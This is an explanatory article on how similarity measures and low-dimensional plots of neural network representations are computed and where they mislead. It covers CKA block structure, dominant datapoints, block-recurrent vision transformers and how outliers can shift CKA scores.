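# How reliable are similarity maps and low-dimensional plots of neural network representations?

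## How similarity maps are made and what can go wrong

A similarity map is a picture of how alike the members of a collection are. Researchers who study neural networks draw these maps from the networks' internal activity. An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit responds to the input with a number, called its activation. One layer of a large network can have thousands of unlabelled units, so the raw numbers are close to unreadable. It is easier to see which inputs produce nearly the same activations, or which layers or networks respond in nearly the same way, and researchers show these similarities in a coloured grid or a scatter plot. Neuroscientists did this with brain recordings before machine-learning researchers did it with networks, and some of the methods below come from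 neuroscience.

A similarity map depends on the network and on the choice of inputs, similarity measure and plotting method. Any of these choices can produce an artefact, which is structure in the map that the network never learned.

### From activations to maps

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of d units. Layers that process images often produce a grid of activations for each input, which researchers flatten into a single row.

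A map of inputs compares the rows in an n-by-n table, where each cell holds the distance or similarity between the network's responses to two inputs.

A map of layers needs one such matrix for every layer, all from the same inputs. A similarity measure gives each pair of layers a score, and the scores are plotted as a heatmap. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, drew one for a 62-layer residual network, whose shortcuts carry a signal past some layers and add it back in later. They traced the heatmap's grid pattern to this design. Activations just after a shortcut resembled other activations just after a shortcut, while those inside the bypassed blocks did not.

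A map of models has one row and one column per network. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) uses such maps to compare recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on three tasks. The networks grouped by architecture under both of the study's similarity measures.

Maps of layers and models, unlike maps of inputs, require comparing networks whose units don't correspond. Both networks receive the same inputs, but unit 17 in one has no counterpart in the other. Reordering a network's units changes nothing of interest, but Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that subtracting the reordered activation matrix from the original almost never gives zero. Every measure below is meant to avoid this problem.

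### Two tiny networks

Four inputs and two units per network are enough to show how the measures work. The inputs are pictures of a black cat, a white cat, a black car and a white car.

| Input | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| White cat | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Black car | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| White car | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

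In both networks, unit 1 separates cats from cars and unit 2 separates black from white. Network A responds strongly to the kind of object and weakly to colour, and network B does the reverse. Either network's activations are enough to recover both properties. Each column already averages to zero, which most of the measures require.

The ordinary (Euclidean) distances between the rows, with the inputs in the order of the table, are

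$$D_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&4&4.47\\2&0&4.47&4\\4&4.47&0&2\\4.47&4&2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad D_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&2&4.47\\4&0&4.47&2\\2&4.47&0&4\\4.47&2&4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In A the black cat is closest to the white cat. In B it is closest to the black car.

### Measures of similarity between representations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two distance matrices directly. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a representation in a brain or a model by its distance matrix alone, so there is no need to match individual units. The user correlates the cells above the diagonal, six in the example, across the two networks. RSA is a family of methods, since the user picks both the distance and the correlation. For A and B, Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances, gives 0.50,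 while Pearson's correlation, which compares their values, gives −0.16. With only six distances, the two networks can look moderately alike or slightly opposed depending on which correlation is used.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products in place of distances. For a representation X with centred columns, the matrix $K=XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of rows, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for a representation Y. Squared distances follow from it by $D_{ij}^2=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sets out. To compare K with L, CKA uses a statistic called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

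$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix H subtracts means, and the trace multiplies the two centred matrices cell by cell and adds up the products. HSIC grows when activations grow, so CKA divides that out. With $h_{KL}$ as shorthand for the HSIC of K and L, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for the HSIC of each matrix with itself,

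$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets CKA geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity matrices, with each matrix treated as a single long vector. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

In the example, the black cat's row of inner products is (5, 3, −3, −5) in network A and (5, −3, 3, −5) in network B. The products of matching cells are 25, −9, −9 and 25, which add up to 32. Each of the other three rows also gives 32, so the four rows total 128. The same sum is 272 both for A with itself and for B with itself. The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

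Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in a way that shows where this number comes from. A principal component of a representation is a pattern across the inputs, $u^i$, along which the activations vary, and its eigenvalue $\lambda^i$ measures how much they vary. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

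Each term is the squared overlap between a component of one network and a component of the other, weighted by the strength (eigenvalue) of both. Suppose network A has a cat-or-car component with eigenvalue 16 and a colour component with eigenvalue 4, while in network B the cat-or-car component has eigenvalue 4 and the colour component 16. Each component overlaps perfectly with its counterpart, but each match contributes only 16 × 4 = 64 because one component is strong and the other weak. If each component had the same eigenvalue in both networks, the score would be 1.

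Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does not use these weights. It finds a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as highly as possible across the inputs, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations, which equals the numerator above with every λ set to 1, up to a constant factor. For A and B the mean is 1, because unit 1 of A correlates perfectly with unit 1 of B, and unit 2 of A with unit 2 of B, whatever their sizes.

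Plain CCA thus gives a faint pattern as much weight as a dominant one, even though the faint pattern may be noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore first applies principal component analysis, keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent, and runs CCA on those. At 99 per cent, SVCCA keeps both components of A and B, and the score stays at 1. At 75 per cent, it keeps only the strongest component of each network, which is object kind in A and colour in B. These are uncorrelated, so the score falls to 0.

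Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points to line up with the other as closely as possible.

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared cells. No rotation or reflection brings A closer to B than it already is, so the distance is √8, or about 2.83. A distance of zero would mean a perfect fit, so lower values mean greater similarity. If B's activations all doubled, the distance would rise to 6. Williams and colleagues also describe a version that first scales both clouds to the same overall size and then reports an angle. For A and B, the angle is about 37 degrees at any scale.

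Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) keeps the least information. For each input i it lists the k nearest other inputs in each representation and counts how many appear on both lists. If $c_i$ is that count, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{nk}$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score depends only on which pictures are neighbours, so their distances need not agree. With k = 1 the two networks score 0, because no picture has the same nearest neighbour in A and B. With k = 2 they score 1, because each picture has the same two nearest neighbours in both networks, though in the opposite order.

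*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues for mKNN over CKA because CKA also compares how far apart two networks place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that distance may not matter. The paper also derives mKNN from CKA by restricting the sum inside CKA to pairs that are near neighbours in both representations, then treating all such pairs as equally close.

### What each measure ignores

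The scores for A and B range from complete disagreement to complete agreement because the measures ignore different changes to a representation. Three kinds of change matter most. A rotation turns the whole cloud of points and leaves all distances unchanged (mathematicians also count reflections and reorderings of units here). A uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. An invertible linear map may also stretch some directions, squeeze others and shear the cloud, as long as the change can be undone. Network B is network A after an invertible linear map that halves the first unit and doubles the second.

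| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | yes | yes | no | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.47 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the cut keeps the same components | 1 (99% cut) or 0 (75% cut) |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no (the angular version does) | no | 2.83 |
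| mKNN | yes | yes | no | 0 (k = 1) or 1 (k = 2) |

For RSA, the entries depend on the distance measure. Neuroscientists often measure the distance between two responses by their correlation across units, and a rotation can then change the result.

Klabunde and colleagues treat this as a matter of definition. Choosing which changes a measure ignores determines which representations count as the same, and "similar" has no meaning until that choice is made. Even ignoring rotation is open to dispute. If each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright, a rotation destroys that meaning, and a measure that ignores rotation is a poor fit.

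The main dispute is about whether similarity scores should ignore invertible linear maps of the activations. The argument for ignoring them starts from the next layer of the network, which multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product XW unchanged, so the network computes the same outputs. Those who favour ignoring these maps conclude that the score shouldn't change either.

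Kornblith and colleagues prove in reply that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, because some such map turns any one of them into any other. For the four pictures, three units are enough, since four inputs span at most three dimensions once the columns are centred. If each network has three units, none of which is a weighted sum of the other two, CCA returns 1 for every pair of networks. Layers often have more units than the researcher has inputs.

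They add that training is sensitive to invertible linear maps. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, at least in the solvable linear case. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly argues that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit's activations, is an invertible linear map and changes how a network behaves. The algebra above is still correct, but it assumes that the next layer compensates exactly for the change, and nothing in training ensures that it does.

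Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA identified it 99.3 per cent of the time, SVCCA at best 15.1 per cent and CCA at best 10.6 per cent. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and one form of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. The results are good evidence against CCA for wide image networks but weaker evidence for CKA in general, since a measure can match layers by position and still give misleading similarity values.

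According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks can share the same essential structure and still get a low CKA score, because unequal scaling or duplicated units change the weights in the sum. If network A in the example gets three extra copies of its colour unit, the colour eigenvalue rises from 4 to 16 and the CKA between A and B rises from 0.47 to 0.86, even though the copies add no information.

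Researchers use the same name for different formulas. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, compared the code from five projects and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA. The versions gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one into another. Some of the difference comes from how they estimate HSIC. The usual estimate includes the diagonal of the similarity matrices, which compares each input with itself, so it tends to be too high when there are few inputs. For A and B, the usual estimate gives a CKA of 0.47, an estimate that leaves out the diagonal gives 0.16, and a third, which also corrects the remaining bias, gives −0.04. Four inputs is an extreme case, but readers can't tell which estimate was used if a paper reports only "CKA".

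### From many dimensions to a flat picture

A heatmap can show any table of scores. To plot inputs or models as points, a researcher has to reduce them from many dimensions to two, which loses some information. Four methods are in common use, and each preserves something different.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points have the most variance, or spread, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and plots each point by its position along these two. The plot omits everything outside these two components, so points can look closer together than they are but never further apart. For example, a plot of network A along its first component alone puts both cats on one spot, and the same plot of network B puts the two black objects on one spot. Kornblith and colleagues used the first two components of one layer to plot the test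 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, for two networks with different starting weights. The two arrangements looked alike, which supports their view that the strong components are consistent from network to network.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) preserves distances. It needs only a distance matrix, not the activations, and places points $z_i$ in the plane so as to make the mismatch with the given distances small, for example by minimising

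$$\sum_{i<j}\left(D_{ij}-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\right)^2$$

Classical MDS gives the same picture as PCA when the distances are Euclidean, while other forms are designed to preserve only the rank order of the distances. *Examining Similarity Structure* describes an early use in brain imaging, where Shimon Edelman and colleagues mapped the human visual cortex's responses to different objects. Because MDS takes any distance matrix, it can also map models, provided that the similarity scores behave like distances. If network P is close to Q and Q is close to R, then P should not be far from R. Williams and colleagues note that the usual forms of CKA and CCA can break this rule, and that taking the inverse cosine of the score fixes this. Even true distances may not fit in two dimensions. For example, four inputs that are all equally far from one another form a pyramid with equal edges, which four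 points in a plane cannot reproduce, so MDS will draw some pairs closer together than others.

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) preserves neighbourhoods. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, and arranges the points in the plane so that the probabilities there come out much the same. Points that were near each other tend to stay near. Longer distances count for very little, so the method can move whole groups of points around the page at almost no cost. The user sets roughly how many neighbours each point should have.

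Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) also preserves neighbourhoods. It builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays the graph out so that linked points attract each other and other points repel each other. One setting controls how many neighbours each point is linked to, and another controls how closely points can be packed in the plot. Like t-SNE, UMAP usually makes random choices, so two runs on the same activations can produce different plots.

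### Stable maps and valid maps

The stability of a similarity map or low-dimensional plot is easy to confuse with its validity. A map is stable if it comes out the same under a change that should not matter, such as a new random seed, a fresh sample of inputs from the same source, or a little noise. It is valid if the structure it shows belongs to the network. Stability can be checked by repeating the procedure and comparing the results. Repetition cannot establish validity, which requires a case where the right answer is known or independent evidence about the network.

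Schütt's *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides both kinds of check for RSA. The stability check is a bootstrap, which draws new sets of subjects and inputs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the comparison between models varies. The validity check applies the method to artificial brain data generated from deep neural networks, where the true model is known, and tests whether the method's conclusions are correct.

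A map can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. The plainest case is CCA on four inputs and three-unit layers, which returns 1 for every seed and every choice of pictures that leaves the units independent, whatever the two networks represent. Procedures that add their own bias can also produce stable errors. In brain imaging, researchers usually estimate each activity pattern from noisy data by linear regression and then compare the patterns. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found that this procedure itself puts spurious structure into the similarity matrix. Adding subjects would not help much if they all went through the same experiment and regression, because the bias would recur each time and averaging would make it look more reliable.

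Instability is harder to interpret because it can come from the plotting method or from the networks themselves. If a t-SNE plot changes when only the plotting seed changes, the plotting method caused the difference, since the activations were identical. But when a heatmap changes after someone retrains the network from new starting weights, the two networks may have learned different things, in which case both heatmaps are valid.

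The known sources of artefacts are these:

- With few inputs and many units, measures such as CKA give two unrelated representations a score well above zero, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show.
- A researcher who searches many pairs of layers and reports only the best match will find higher scores in deeper networks, even by chance.
- Noise in the activations makes measured distances larger than the true ones.
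- A few inputs with very large activations can dominate a score that is supposed to describe thousands.
- Two networks' distance matrices can agree because the chosen inputs differ in some obvious way, such as brightness, that almost any system would register.
- PCA and MDS can bend a simple gradient into an arch or a circle.
- t-SNE and UMAP can show clusters, or gaps between clusters, that depend on the settings.
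- A measure can respond to geometry that has no effect on what the network does, or miss a small change that has a large one.

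## Blocks in layer-by-layer heatmaps

Heatmaps of very wide or very deep image networks often contain a large bright square, where every layer in a long consecutive run scores as highly similar to every other. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith called this the block structure in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). Two years later, they traced the square to a small group of test images, though some evidence supports the more obvious reading that these layers repeat one another.

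For the first study they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The deep CIFAR-10 networks had up to 164 layers, and the wide ones had up to ten times the usual number of channels, the separate filters a layer applies to an image. They computed linear CKA between every pair of layers on the test images, using an unbiased estimate of HSIC, so the bias that raises CKA on small samples cannot explain the result.

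Heatmaps of small networks showed the familiar checkerboard caused by shortcut connections. In larger networks a block appeared, mostly in the later layers. Its size and position changed with the random seed, but it appeared with all five seeds plotted for one deep and one wide design. Wide networks without shortcuts also had blocks. Network size relative to the amount of training data seemed to matter more than size alone, because narrower and shallower networks also developed blocks when trained on fewer images.

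### Evidence that the layers are redundant

Nguyen and colleagues used two tests that do not depend on CKA to check whether the layers inside a block contribute little. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that sees only one layer's activations, on each layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last in networks without a block, but barely improved inside the block in networks with one. Second, they deleted one group of layers at a time, leaving the shortcuts in place so that the signal skipped the missing layers. Deletions in the middle stage hardly changed the test accuracy of a network with a block, but lowered it in networks without one.

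Other results fit less well. The layers in a block still transform their inputs. Each uses a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and the share of zeros was about the same inside the block as outside it. When two copies of a large network were trained from different random starting weights, their layers outside the block showed some resemblance, but the layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Small networks had no such gap, and a heatmap comparing two copies looked much like one comparing a copy with itself. If the block held the main result of training, it is odd that this result differed between copies.

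### How one component takes over the score

Inside a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance and is nearly the same in every layer. When CKA is written in terms of principal components, each eigenvalue appears squared in the score of a layer with itself, so a strong component counts for far more than its share of the variance.

Suppose two layers each have one component with eigenvalue 90 and ten with eigenvalue 1. The first component holds 90 per cent of the variance but contributes 8,100 of the 8,110 in the sum of squared eigenvalues. If the layers share only that component, their CKA is 8,100/8,110, or 0.999. If they agree perfectly on the other ten but their first components are uncorrelated, their CKA is 10/8,110, or 0.001. Sharing only the first component still gives a CKA of 0.98 when that component has eigenvalue 50 and fifty others have eigenvalue 1,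 so that it holds half the variance.

As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, the whole score reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\langle u_X^1,u_Y^1\rangle^2$$

which compares the two first components and ignores everything else. Layers of one network share that component and score close to 1. Layers of two networks with different first components score close to 0, however well they agree otherwise.

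Nguyen and colleagues tested this by subtracting the first component from every layer before computing CKA, and the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the same subtraction left the heatmap mostly unchanged. This explained the high scores, but not what the component represented or why it differed between seeds.

### Dominant datapoints

The first component has a value for every test image. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that most of these values were small, but a minority were orders of magnitude larger than the median. They called the images with the large values dominant datapoints.

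The dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different random seed. In each network, the same images were dominant at layers far apart in the block, which is why those layers shared a first component. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme images, and the images with the highest values changed from layer to layer. Networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue rather than photographs, also had dominant images, which had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

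These images produce very large activations that point in similar directions, so a few of them can account for most of the variance. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images produce activations 30 times as large as the rest, all in one direction, while the other images have activations of size 1 scattered over many directions. The variance along the shared direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 900, or about 8.9, and the other 9,900 images together contribute about 1. One per cent of the images then account for 90 per cent of the variance, as in the example with eigenvalue 90. If a different hundred images produce the large activations in a network trained from another seed, the two networks' first components are almost uncorrelated, and the CKA between the networks falls close to zero.

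Background colour alone was enough to produce the large activations. Photographs with blue backgrounds may have other things in common, such as sky or aeroplanes, so Nguyen and colleagues tested plain images filled with the colour of a photograph's top left pixel. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to plain blue than to the photographs, and much less to plain white. The other network did the reverse, and plain green had little effect on either.

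### The removal test

If the dominant images cause the block, it should disappear when CKA is computed without them. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the test images by their value on the first component of one layer inside the block, removed those at the top, and recomputed CKA on the rest, without retraining or altering the networks. Removing the top 10 per cent eliminated the block in all three runs of the 164-layer network that they examined, and in one run removing 1 per cent was enough.

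Some weakening was certain, since they chose those images because they contributed to that component. But another component could have taken its place and preserved the block, and none did. The loss of a tenth of the data probably doesn't explain the result. Removing images at random would leave the dominant ones as common as before, so by the arithmetic above the block should survive. Three runs of one design is a small sample, though the test gave the same result for a wide 38-layer network.

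Dominant images are not always rare. In a batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant for the wide network and only 2 for the 164-layer network. The percentage of images to remove therefore depends on the network. Someone who removed 1 per cent and still saw a block could wrongly conclude that the block did not depend on a few inputs.

Removing the dominant images reduced the blocks more than changing the similarity measure did. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the inner products in CKA with either cosine similarity, which ignores the size of activations, or a kernel based on distance. Linear CKA gave especially strong blocks, but the dominant images influenced every version. They still formed a tight group under cosine similarity because their activations point in the same direction. Once the researchers removed these images, no version showed a large block. The blocks are one example of CKA's broader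 sensitivity to outliers, which others have since proved mathematically and used to alter heatmaps deliberately.

The heatmap also depends on the test images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks remained when the test images were CIFAR-100 photographs or slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but tissue images gave a very different heatmap.

### Training the block away

The heatmap stabilized long before the representations did, so a stable heatmap did not mean that the layers in the block had finished learning. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 passes through the data, the heatmap changed little after the twentieth pass. Yet the activations inside the block remained quite unlike the final ones for much of the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing.

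Nguyen and colleagues then changed the training itself. At each step they estimated the share of a layer's variance that its first component held, and added a penalty to the training objective whenever the share went above 20 per cent:

$$\text{penalty}=\alpha\max(\text{share}-0.2,\;0)$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. It eliminated the block, and accuracy on test images did not suffer.

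| Training data | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 164 layers | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers | 74.0% | 75.2% |

A network can therefore do the task just as well without a block. It is less clear that the block hurt accuracy, because the gains are small and, as Nguyen and colleagues caution, the penalty may change other things that affect accuracy.

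Randomly altering the colours of the training images also reduced the block, as expected if the block depended on background colour. The penalty also made networks trained from different seeds resemble each other more. This is consistent with dominant images having hidden what the networks had in common, but the penalty may also have led the networks to learn more similar things.

### Is the block an artefact?

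Whether the block is reliable depends on what someone takes it to show. It is a valid sign that a few images drive many layers in the same direction. The large activations are real, since the network learned its response to blue or white backgrounds in training, and the same images dominate layer after layer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the block reflects simple facts about the dataset rather than noise.

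A block does not show that all its layers do the same thing. A dominant component can bring CKA close to 1 even if the layers treat the other 99 per cent of images in unrelated ways. Low scores between two large networks trained from different seeds also don't show that the networks learned different things about most images, because a dominant component can make them look more different than they are.

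The probe and deletion results are still useful evidence, since neither method uses CKA. They show that some layers in the block add little to accuracy, but those layers don't necessarily repeat their neighbours. A layer may make a small correction of its own, which the network can lose because the shortcut connection still carries the main signal past the deleted layer. Testing for repetition requires replacing one layer with another.

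All of this evidence comes from image networks that are large relative to their training sets. Nguyen and colleagues chose that setting because it is common in fields such as medical imaging. They leave open how far the findings extend to language models, whose training data are much larger and more varied.

### Can one layer replace a whole block?

Heatmaps of vision transformers (ViTs) also show blocks. A ViT cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers with the same design. An extra class token gathers information about the whole image. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found blocks in a wide range of these models and tested whether one layer, used repeatedly, could replace a whole block.

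Jacobs and colleagues made their heatmaps from the cosine similarity between a token's representation at one layer and the same token's representation at another. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a few images with huge activations cannot dominate the average as they do in linear CKA. It can still be high simply because ViTs also have shortcut connections, which carry most of one layer's representation into the next. Jacobs and colleagues warn that similar representations do not guarantee similar function.

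Their block-recurrent hypothesis holds that a trained ViT with many layers can run on a few distinct layers, each applied several times in a row. The substitute has to match the original's activations at every depth ℓ, on average over images x, to within a tolerance ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left\lVert f_\ell(x)-\left(B_k^{(n_k)}\circ\dots\circ B_1^{(n_1)}\right)(x)\right\rVert_F\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f_\ell$ gives the original activations, and $B_j^{(n_j)}$ is the $j$-th shared layer applied $n_j$ times. The $n_j$ add up to $\ell$, so the substitute has fewer weights but doesn't reduce computation. Requiring a match at every depth rules out a substitute that reaches the right answer through different intermediate activations.

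To build one, Jacobs and colleagues used an algorithm that divides the heatmap into consecutive runs of layers with high average similarity. For each run, they trained one shared layer to reproduce the original activations. The shared layer first received a mixture of the original activations and its own earlier outputs, and later only its own outputs. They then joined the shared layers, trained them together, and called the result Raptor.

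Their main test used a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model. When they used two shared layers, one replaced layers 1 to 7 and the other replaced layers 8 to 12. They froze each model and trained small output modules for three tasks: naming the object in an image, labelling every pixel, and estimating how far away things are.

| Model | Classification accuracy (%) | Pixel labelling (overlap score) | Distance error (lower is better) |
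|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 shared layers | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 shared layers | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 shared layers | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Raptor keeps 96 per cent of the original model's classification accuracy with two shared layers and 98 per cent with three. Performance falls more on the other two tasks. With two shared layers, the overlap score drops by about a sixth, and even with four, Raptor does worse than the smaller DINOv2 on both tasks. Reusing layers seems to preserve what an image shows better than the detail of where things are.

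Swapping layers within the original network tests whether they are interchangeable more directly than training a shared layer to replace them. The shared layer could succeed by learning a compromise between the original layers during its long training run, even if they were not interchangeable. Jacobs and colleagues replaced up to three DINOv2 layers with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copy came from the same block and collapsed when it came from a different one. Like stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another, the swap tests whether one part can replace another.

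The block boundaries also gave some information about function. On a ViT adapted to CIFAR-100, Raptors that followed the heatmap's boundaries were often more accurate than Raptors with random boundaries by over one standard deviation. In smaller experiments, randomly skipping layers more often during training made the layers more similar and the network easier to reproduce with shared layers.

However, the reuse is not exact. Each shared layer receives its current depth as a number and rescales parts of its computation accordingly, so the layer that replaces layers 1 to 7 behaves a little differently each time. Adding this adjustment to a partly trained Raptor with three shared layers raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent.

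Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained ViTs better than those of trained ones, so a good reconstruction is not by itself a sign of something the network learned. Untrained layers may be easy to reproduce because they do little that is useful. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the blocks come partly from the ViT's design and partly from training. Their accuracy scores and layer swaps are better evidence about the trained network, because an untrained network has no useful accuracy to preserve.

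## Changing a CKA score by moving a few points

A few dominant images can control CKA in large image networks. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved how far the score falls when part of a representation moves. They then chose CKA heatmaps and trained networks to produce them, with little change in accuracy.

### The subset-translation theorem

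Take a representation X with centred columns and make an exact copy. Leave a subset S of the inputs where it is, and move every other row of the copy a distance c in one direction, v. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, and $m_S$ is their average activation vector in X. The middle fraction compares the squared length of that average with the average squared length of all the rows. It is large only if S already sits well to one side of the cloud. PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the activations really use, computed from the eigenvalues of X:

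$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Ten equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 10, and one dominant eigenvalue gives a ratio close to 1.

The proof rests on what happens to the copy when c is very large. Centring the copy shifts the inputs in S by −(1−ρ)c along v and all the others by ρc. This pattern eventually swamps everything else, so the copy has in effect one component, which records only whether an input moved. Write t for the pattern, with the value −(1−ρ) for inputs in S and ρ for the rest. The copy's similarity matrix becomes proportional to $tt^\top$, and CKA approaches

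$$\frac{t^\top XX^\top t}{(t^\top t)\,\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F}$$

The numerator equals $n^2\rho^2\lVert m_S\rVert^2$. In the denominator, $t^\top t$ is $n\rho(1-\rho)$ and the norm is $n\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. Dividing gives the theorem. Davari and colleagues reach the same result by expanding every inner product in powers of $c$ and keeping only the highest power. The limit does not depend on the direction $v$.

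How far the score falls depends on which points move. Network A, from the four-picture example, already separates cats from cars, so moving both cats far from both cars leaves CKA at 0.97. Moving the two black objects away from the two white ones lowers it to 0.24, because colour is the weaker pattern in A. Moving the black cat alone lowers it to 0.40.

### One outlier among 10,000 inputs

The subset S can be a single input. Moving all the other rows together is then equivalent to moving that row the opposite way, because centring removes any shift shared by all rows. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1−ρ) is 1/9,999. If the single input started at a typical distance from the centre, the norm ratio is 1. If the participation ratio is 25, its square root is 5. The limit of the CKA score is then 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points are unchanged.

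However, the point has to move a long way. In this example, if the other inputs vary little along v, CKA falls to about 0.7 once the outlier has moved 45 times the typical length of an activation vector, and to 0.1 after about 140 times that length. If 100 inputs move together, the same drops require moving them only about 4.5 and 14 times that length.

Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 training images and moved one response at a time, by up to 5,000 units. CKA fell to low values, but only at what they call relatively high distances.

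### The same classifier with a different score

One corollary of the theorem concerns classification. Suppose a flat boundary separates the inputs in S from the rest. If v is parallel to the boundary, the moved points stay the same distance from it. The same classifier therefore separates both versions with the same margins (the distances from the boundary to the nearest points), but CKA still falls to its limit as c grows. The shift also has no effect on the next layer of the network if that layer's weights are at right angles to v.

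To test this on real activations, Davari and colleagues used a standard linear classifier to find boundaries between the ten CIFAR-10 classes in the same hidden layer. They then moved a whole class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA soon dropped to about 0, even though a single linear classifier got over 90 per cent of the images right both before and after the move.

They also drew 10,000 random points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with sides of length 1 and centres 1.1 apart. They then moved the second set of points in a random direction, and CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2. A shift of 10 brings the score to about 0.22, and the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 as the shift grows.

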